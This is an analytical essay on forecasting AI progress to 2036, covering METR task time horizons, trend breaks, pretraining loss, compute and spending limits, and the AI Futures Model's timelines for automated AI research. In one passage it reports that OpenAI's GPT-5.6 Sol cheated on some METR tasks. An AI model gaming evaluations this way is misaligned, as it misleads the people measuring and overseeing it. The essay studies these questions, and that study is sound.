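METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the 50% task time horizon over 2019 to 2025 and describes this as seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. The difference hardly matters over a year, but over ten years 196 days gives 18.6 doublings and seven months gives 17.1, so the rounding alone changes the projected time horizon by a factor of 2.8.

More recent data show faster growth. The doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. For METR's chart, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a figure of "four months", which is between the two.

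These rates depend on the tasks as well as on the models. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and dropped some faulty ones. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131 for the same models. Over ten years, the shorter doubling time makes the projection more than fifty times higher.

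The newest measurements are the least certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last increase, from 3 hours to 12 in six months, implies a doubling time of three months. But David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. At the low end of that interval, the doubling time over those six months would be about eight months, and at the high end about six weeks.

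The noise comes from a shortage of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. On 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR began warning that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. In June it could not produce a sound figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 50% task time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months, or more than two and a half years if it doubles every seven.

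METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that the models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. The May 2026 reading of 3.1 hours at 80% success is still the most convenient starting point for a worked example. It is well inside the range the tasks could measure.

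A forecaster can test a growth rate by using it to predict results that are already known. In February 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% task time horizon of about an hour. At the long-run trend of doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached 3.3 hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for that month was 12 hours, with a wide interval that began at 5 hours. Doubling every four months would have given 8 hours, which is inside the interval. The seven-month trend had fitted six years of data well, but its forecast was too low within a year of publication.

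The time-horizon scale itself is also in some doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks with a method that estimates from the data how human time relates to difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 minutes and 30, then climbs steadily, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent speed-up harder to dismiss, because models took 21 months, from GPT-4 to o1, to cross most of the easy stretch and then moved through the harder one faster. It also makes a ten-year forecast less reliable, because the relation between time and difficulty has one flat stretch where METR has plenty of data, and nobody knows what it looks like for tasks that take a person a year.

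### Has the trend already broken?

A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more adjustable parameters. A better fit is therefore weak evidence of a real change in the growth rate. The evidence is stronger if the bent line also predicts later points, if the bend remains when the forecaster drops one or two AI models from the data, and if its cause is known.

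The 2024 break does reasonably well on these tests. Epoch AI examined four measures, including the ECI, and found that progress on three of them sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which OpenAI and others trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics. The exception was an index of results from WeirdML V2, which a single straight line fitted best. That test allows models five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. One explanation Epoch AI offers is that the new training had not focused on that kind of work. If so, progress sped up in 2024 only for certain skills, and forecasts of other skills, such as negotiation, shouldn't assume the faster rate.

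The ECI's slope roughly doubled at the 2024 break. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist examined the trend company by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, and found that the doubling came almost wholly from OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025, when their slope doubled too and Anthropic took the lead. No company's slope has doubled more than once, and the frontier is not moving at four times its original speed, although someone tracking only the best model at each date might count two doublings and expect a third.

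The cause of Anthropic's break is in dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the best of it. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as the blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and suspects that the main cause is AI's help with the research, though it warned that the finding may hold only for well-specified tasks. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic was late to get the same boost from reasoning that OpenAI got in 2024. The shape of the break is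 also uncertain. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart with different sets of models and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matched the data quite well.

The choice between these explanations makes little difference to a forecast for 2027 but a large difference to a ten-year forecast, because a jump adds a fixed amount while a steeper slope adds an amount that grows every year.

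### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

The other recent break is in pretraining loss, a more basic quantity. Developers first train a language model on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model's pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a private sample of its own code.

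OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, and that of the model with which the company's breakthroughs in mathematics began at about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model. The company expects further surprising abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Loss can follow an extremely regular trend without showing forecasters which abilities will appear at a given level, and nobody knew beforehand that the breakthroughs in mathematics would begin at about 0.76.

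In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's data on METR's behalf. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The chart caused some alarm, and it needs closer examination before anyone extends either segment.

The slow segment isn't really a trend, because nearly all its progress happened in one step at the beginning. GPT-4 came out only months after ChatGPT, yet the drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 equals more than three and a half years of decline at 0.022 a year. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The record consists of a step, a long plateau and another steep fall.

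That fits the explanation in *gw's Shortform*, by gw (2026), that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If this explanation is right, the steep slope should ease once OpenAI has caught up. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute and a smaller part to automation, although it adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. The measurement is also uncertain, because the sample is small and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens partway through the series. Catching up seems to me the more likely explanation for most of the break, but data from a few more models should show whether that's right, because catching up can't go on for long.

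Neither segment can continue to 2036. A loss of 0.76 that fell by 0.156 a year would reach zero in under five years. Zero loss would mean predicting every token of the code with certainty, which is impossible because some of what programmers write is arbitrary. The lowest achievable loss is therefore above zero, but nobody knows its value. As models approach it, smaller falls in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability, so a flattening curve wouldn't show that AI had stopped improving.

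Loss also leaves out much of what has improved, so a forecaster who relies on it alone can miss large gains. Kaplan (2026), whose *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's loss hardly moved, while the task time horizon rose about ninetyfold, from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours.

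### Projecting 3.1 hours to 2036

Ten years is 120 months, enough for about 17 doublings if each takes seven months, or 30 if each takes four. The table starts from the 80% task time horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Years ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 25 hours | 2.4 |
| 2 | 33 hours | 198 hours | 5.9 |
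| 5 | 7 months of work | 51 years of work | 86 |
| 10 | 224 years of work (×145,000) | 1.7 million years of work (×1.07 billion) | about 7,400 |

The two rates give answers that a planner could treat as much the same after one year, but they differ enormously after ten. At the 89-day rate there would be 41 doublings in ten years, and an AI would complete, four times out of five, a task equal to about a year's work by the world's whole labour force. Perhaps no single task of that size exists, because METR defines a task as a piece of work that can't be split into independent parts.

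All the later rows are far beyond what anyone can check. METR's warning applies above 16 hours, which the 80% figure would pass after about 17 months at the slower rate and nine and a half months at the faster one. METR can add longer tasks, as it did in November, but it can't time people on a task that takes 224 years, and even a one-year task would be slow and expensive to calibrate.

We also can't tell from the data when the curve will bend downwards. METR found that an exponential fitted its measurements up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR did not try to fit a logistic curve, the S-shape of growth with a ceiling, because the early part of an S looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the early data produce very different ceilings. The good fit of an exponential so far is therefore compatible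 with growth stopping in 2029 or continuing past 2036.

### How much wider the error band should be

Errors accumulate as a trend is extended, so the margin around the line should widen each year. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how fast the errors grow and tested the result on historical data for 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it moves by a constant amount plus a random shock. The same model can describe a task time horizon counted in doublings.

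Call the variance of one year's shock K². Over t years the shocks add up to a variance of K²t. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift, and if she does so from m years of data, her estimate has a variance of K²/m. She repeats that mistake every year, so after t years it contributes K²t²/m. The total variance of her error is

K²(t + t²/m)

With six years of data, as METR had in 2025, the standard error is √(1 + 1/6), or 1.1 yearly shocks, at one year and √(10 + 100/6), or 5.2 yearly shocks, at ten years. The second term, which comes from not knowing the growth rate, is larger than the first when the horizon is longer than the record. At ten years it accounts for over 60% of the variance, and only a longer record can reduce it. Farmer and Lafond also found that good years tend to follow good years in their data, which makes the real errors larger than in this simple version.

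Suppose, for illustration, that a typical yearly shock to the task time horizon is three quarters of a doubling. The standard error at ten years is then 3.9 doublings, a factor of about 15 in either direction. A forecaster who started from the seven-month rate would forecast a time horizon of 224 years of work, with a range from 15 years to about 3,300.

Even that band is too narrow. The two columns of the table differ by 13 doublings at ten years, which is more than three standard errors, so under the formula the four-month column should be almost impossible. Yet models have been improving at roughly that rate since 2023. The formula assumes that the drift never changes, but the breaks in the ECI suggest that it does. A forecaster can respond by assigning a probability to each of several rates and applying the formula to each. The final range then depends mostly on how she divides the probability,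 which is a matter of judgement that curve fitting can't settle.

### Whether the inputs can keep growing

Trends in capability depend on trends in companies' inputs, which have physical and financial limits that are easier to estimate. The most important input is compute. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. If it quadrupled every year, it would multiply about a million times (4¹⁰) in ten years.

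Better chips will provide only a small part of that increase in compute. If the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, roughly its recent pace, it will grow 29-fold in ten years. Spending would have to rise by the remaining factor of about 36,000.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Ben Cottier and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. Starting from a round $1 billion today, growth by a factor of 4/1.4, or about 2.9, a year would bring the cost of one run to $190 billion after five years and $1.6 trillion after seven. After ten years it would be $36 trillion, nearly a third of what the world economy now produces in a year. These figures cover only the part of the chips' working life that the run uses up, and buying the chips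 would cost many times more. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $650 billion in 2026 across all their businesses. A lack of money would therefore stop the trend in the early 2030s, unless AI by then earned unprecedented sums.

Electricity and chips may limit growth sooner. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the tightest constraint and chip manufacturing the next. Training runs that grow fourfold a year from GPT-4 reach that size in late 2029, so on their estimate the trend can last until about the end of the decade. That supports a four-year forecast, but a forecast for 2036 needs six more years at the same pace, or another factor of 4,096. In a 2025 study, Epoch AI and the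 electricity research institute EPRI expected the largest training runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. If a run draws 1 gigawatt now, and chips become 1.4 times more energy-efficient each year, a 2036 run on this trend would draw 36,000 gigawatts, about ten times the world's current electricity use. Longer training runs would reduce the figure, but only by a small factor.

Growth in compute will therefore almost certainly slow within the ten years. Suppose compute keeps growing fourfold a year for five years, after which spending levels off and better chips alone increase it 1.4-fold a year. Compute then grows about 5,500-fold by 2036 instead of a millionfold. If each doubling of compute still produces as many doublings of the task time horizon as it did when the horizon was doubling every seven months, the 80% figure in May 2036 is about two and a half years of work, compared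 with 224 years without the slowdown. I chose both assumptions only to show the size of the effect.

Capability depends only loosely on compute, however, because developers also find ways to get more from the same chips. METR concluded that compute growth does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that such gains can be large. It is uncertain whether they would continue if the supply of compute levelled off. They could slow because researchers need compute for the experiments that test their ideas, but AI that does much of the research could help sustain them.

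### What the line leaves out

Even if the projection were right about the tests, a forecaster would still need to know how test results carry over to ordinary work, and the evidence from 2026 is fairly discouraging. METR's *Notes* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which AI repairs real software, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models that top its capabilities index. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

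Part of the explanation is that developers train models on tasks that a computer can mark, because reinforcement learning needs quick, clear feedback. Benchmarks consist of such tasks for much the same reason. Models can therefore improve faster on benchmarks than in general, even if no company sets out to train for a particular test.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with those recorded inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times those recorded inside OpenAI and 41 times those recorded inside Google. A constant gap of 33 times equals five doublings. It would delay the forecast by about 20 months if task length doubles every four months, or by three years if it doubles every seven. A delay of that size is one of the smaller uncertainties in a ten-year forecast.

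Naam's more serious charge is that the gap is widening, which would mean that real work follows a slower trend. The evidence so far is mixed. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October were more successful on the longer tasks than agents in March had been on tasks half as long. At that modest level of reliability, the length of task more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. The length of task that agents complete with 80% success may be growing more slowly, and that is the figure an employer would care about. Results also varied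 by type of work within the company, with agents succeeding on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but 25% of those in writing code to run finished models.

A trend is still the best guide to the next year or so, if the forecaster uses the recent rate and refits it with each new reading. She should distrust the trend when the uncertainty in the latest reading is larger than a year's growth, as it was for Opus 4.6, or when a change of tasks or scoring rules changes the result more than a new model does. By those standards, METR's chart was already hard to rely on by the spring of 2026.

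For 2036, the method gives an 80% task time horizon of two and a half working years if compute growth slows early, a couple of centuries at the old rate, and over a million years at the recent rate. I would not put a probability on any of these figures without a theory of why the rate changes. Even the lowest is remarkable, because few people ever complete a single well-defined task that takes two and a half years. But the horizon could be shorter still if growth slows before 2031 or additional compute starts to yield smaller gains.

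## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

AI progress has changed speed before, and nobody can tell from a fitted line when it will do so again. Forecasters use causal models to try to work out what produces the growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, contains a small example. METR's task time horizon was growing unusually fast while developers were raising the share of compute they spent on reinforcement learning. Because a share can't rise forever, the essay forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training made up a sizeable part of the total. The forecast may turn out wrong, but anyone can check whether the reason for it still holds.

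A more important cause for 2036 is that AI now does part of the work of improving AI. If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating, and every trend line fitted to past data would be too low.

### From brains to feedback

The best-known early causal model left this feedback out. In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI with an impact like the industrial revolution's, and when somebody could afford it. She based her compute estimates on biology. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in thirty years. She estimated that evolution used about 10⁴¹ operations. She spread her probability over a range of such figures, added assumptions about chip prices, spending and algorithms, and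 got a median of about 2050.

Later data contradicted Cotra's assumption about algorithms more than any of her others. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that for language models the halving time had been about eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement 16-fold, while halving every eight months reduces it about 33,000-fold. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median date for transformative AI to about 2040 and put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at 35%. The biological figures have been of little help in forecasting. GPT-4's training used about twenty times as many operations as a human brain performs in thirty years, but GPT-4 did not transform the economy.

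Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added the feedback in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, AI gradually takes over tasks throughout the economy, including the design of chips and algorithms, and automating each task speeds up the automation of the next ones. He estimated that going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them would probably take about three years. But he still had to estimate how much compute full automation would need, which he based largely on Cotra's anchors.

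### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group under the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a model that does without the brain comparisons. The AI Futures Model starts from what AI already does inside AI companies. Its users supply forecasts of how many people the leading company will employ and how much compute it will have for training and for experiments. The model then repeats a cycle of calculations, moving forward a little in time with each round:

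1. It combines the coding that AI agents do with the coding that people do.
2. From this labour and the compute for experiments, it works out how much experimenting the company can do. Neither input can fully replace the other.
3. It multiplies the result by "research taste", which is how much the company learns from an average experiment. Taste depends on who, or what, chooses the experiments.
4. The accumulated research makes training more efficient, though each further gain takes more research than the last.
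5. More efficient training and more compute produce a more capable AI, which does more of the coding in step 1 and chooses better experiments in step 3.

The three milestones are defined by AI's capability, not its deployment. The first is the automated coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the superhuman AI researcher, at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. The third is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

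Forecasters must set most of the model's parameters by judgement, such as how capable an AI must be before it counts as an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses three methods, which extrapolate the task time horizon, the coding uplift inside AI companies, and the leading company's revenue. For the first method, Kokotajlo originally required an 80% task time horizon of three years. He reduced this to one year in April because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). If the horizon doubles every four months, this change brings the forecast arrival of the automated coder forward by more than six months.

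In August, Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods, which he took as some reason for confidence. This agreement is weak evidence because he had chosen the settings for all three. Lifland and colleagues admit they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. Each also adjusts the model's result for whatever he thinks it leaves out. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he thought that was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

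### The wait for an automated coder, by hand

Lifland and colleagues also offer a version simple enough to work out on paper. It assumes that coding uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of 1x means that AI is no help at all. If the uplift is u now, doubling takes d months, and coding counts as automated at an uplift of U, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

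Kokotajlo's values in August were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20x. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028. The table varies one value at a time, and the doubling time in its last row is invented.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait |
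|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months |
| 2x | 24 months | 20x | 8.5 years |

Present uplift is hard to measure, but it affects the forecast less than the doubling time does. The figures of 1.04x and 1.2x are the ends of the range METR found in a study of software developers. METR thinks this range is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Even the lowest figure only about doubles the wait, whereas the whole wait is proportional to the doubling time. The formula doesn't allow growth to stop, so it always produces a date, however doubtful the assumption that uplift will keep doubling.

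The doubling time is based mainly on asking people at Anthropic how much AI helps them. Their average answer rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. In a review of an Anthropic risk report from February, METR (2026) had already criticised this sort of evidence for its small samples, its framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

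Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports, but the amount of code is an imperfect measure of research output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies a researcher uplift of more than 2x if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some colleagues disagree. In one standard economic model, research output grows with the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is a third (an invented figure), eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the research. A comment on Kwa's post argues that if other work took up half of researchers' time and strictly limited what they could do, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. An eightfold rise is therefore evidence against a limit that strict, unless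 much of the new code is padding.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR looked inside Anthropic for evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and AI use, as well as test scores for unreleased models.

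The main published measurement behind METR's estimate of a doubled pace uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it includes the newest unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

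METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it found the interviews consistent with AI having doubled the pace. But it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI contributes mostly by assisting human researchers. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

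The estimate depends heavily on choices about the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

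Outsiders can't resolve these questions, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and its redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. Even METR's team, which saw the evidence, had some internal disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The assessment is still the best evidence that the feedback has begun, though it is much weaker evidence of how strong the feedback is.

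### The forecasts from April 2025 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario was faster than its authors expected. Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was 2028, and others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the authors, suggested treating the story as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Its details were less likely still, and in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the kind of goals the AIs develop in the story.

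The team's later forecasts need careful comparison because the milestone in the headlines kept changing. Each column below tracks one person's median for one milestone.

| Date of forecast | Automated coder: Kokotajlo | Automated coder: Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher: Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher: Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – | – |
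| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | – | – | 2027 | 2027 |

April 2025 is missing because the forecast then was for a "superhuman coder", which is somewhat harder to reach than an automated coder. Lifland's median for it was 2030. By December he did not expect even the easier milestone until early 2032, so his forecast had moved later by more than a year. Every revision in 2026 was to an earlier date. The April 2026 revision came mostly from new task time horizons, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In August the team added the methods based on uplift and revenue.

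The November revision came mainly from METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's figures that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 (80% of a doubling, or 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three.

In response, the team kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, only three months away. When the team also required an effect of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later again. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

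Filtering like this can mislead when an observation falls in the last 4% of a model's predictions, because the model may be wrong and the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons. In the typical surviving simulation, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding about independent contributions, or with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes large gaps in AI's judgement about which goals to pursue. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

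The observation may also be wrong. With the 1.4x figure for all developers and the same 80% share, the effect of AI would be about 1.3x. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Whether the model failed badly in November therefore depends partly on which developers' benchmark scores count.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* contained enough numerical predictions for its authors to compare them with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario. In February 2026, they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to 75%, and in August the team gave a range of 70–90%.

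A forecaster can turn such a figure into a date. The scenario allowed 21 months for the automation of coding, from April 2025 to January 2027. At 65% of that pace, automation would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. This calculation assumes that the same percentage will apply to stages that have not begun. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay automation until mid-2028.

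Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the scenario's 85%. Progress in task time horizons was on schedule compared with the model's central path, but at 66% of the predicted pace compared with the curve on the team's original chart, which contained an error.

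Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centres, while uplift, which drives the whole scenario, was at only 17% of its predicted level. One of the scenario's defenders pointed out in reply that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. In November the team concluded from METR's report that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this reversal must reflect real progress, but part of it comes from a change in how the team measured uplift, since it based the earlier grade on its own estimates and the later one on a change in benchmark scores.

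### Responsive or too sensitive?

Forecasters had a great deal of evidence in 2026 that should have changed their minds. thezvi thinks most people who revised their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, but worries that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. A small change in the estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research can produce a very large change in the forecast date.

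A forecaster's revisions can be tested for overreaction. Suppose she gives an event with a fixed deadline a probability of p. If she reasons well, the squares of all her later changes should add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. A move from 50% to 80% adds 0.09, so going from 50% to 80% and back twice adds 0.36. Exceeding the limit once could be bad luck, but a forecaster who exceeds it on question after question is reacting to noise. The AI Futures Project publishes full probability curves, so anyone can apply this test to its forecasts as its record grows.

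The swings in the median matter less for 2036 than they seem to, at least for the first milestone. In August Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, and Halstead gave 80% by January 2035. Lifland gave 50% by January 2030 but 90% only by October 2070, because he allows much more for factors the model omits. Moving a median from 2032 to 2028 doesn't change any of these probabilities for 2036 very much, but it does change how many years AI will have had by then to improve itself.

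### The main objections

In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal criticised the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the task time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take 5/0.1, or 50, months in total. The curve therefore reaches any task length within that time, almost regardless of how capable AI is today. titotal found little evidence for such a curve and showed that the model's results depended on it.

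The team accepted some of the criticisms but defended the idea behind the curve, that an AI able to do a year-long task may need little more skill to do a two-year one. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues were themselves listing the disagreement about this curve among the method's "huge weaknesses". They now prefer coding uplift, partly because it depends less on the curve. This change answers titotal's specific complaint, but a few guesses still determine the date.

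O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster coding only shifts the bottleneck, because researchers who can write and debug an experiment in hours still need chips, power and clean data to run it. In October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Even if staff are right about their own work, the company's research could speed up much less. Suppose that 45% of research time, an invented figure, goes on steps that AI doesn't speed up, and that the rest goes 12 times as fast. The overall speed-up is then 1/(0.45 + 0.55/12), or 2.0 times, and infinitely fast help with the rest would raise it only to 2.2.

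The AI Futures Model treats compute for experiments as a separate input, so it allows for compute to limit progress. How soon this would happen is disputed. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, but it is not confident, and its view changed several times as it learned more. Even if METR is right about 2027, that is weak evidence about 2031.

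Some steps also have to happen one after another. A company can't benefit from a better training method until it has trained a model with it, which may take months. Until August the AI Futures Model left out this delay, and including it made very fast accelerations less likely. Halstead also required, with 25% probability, at least six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI, to cover delays nobody has thought of. Such delays matter a great deal to a forecast for 2028 but less to a ten-year forecast, since even a six-month cycle leaves room for twenty rounds of improvement.

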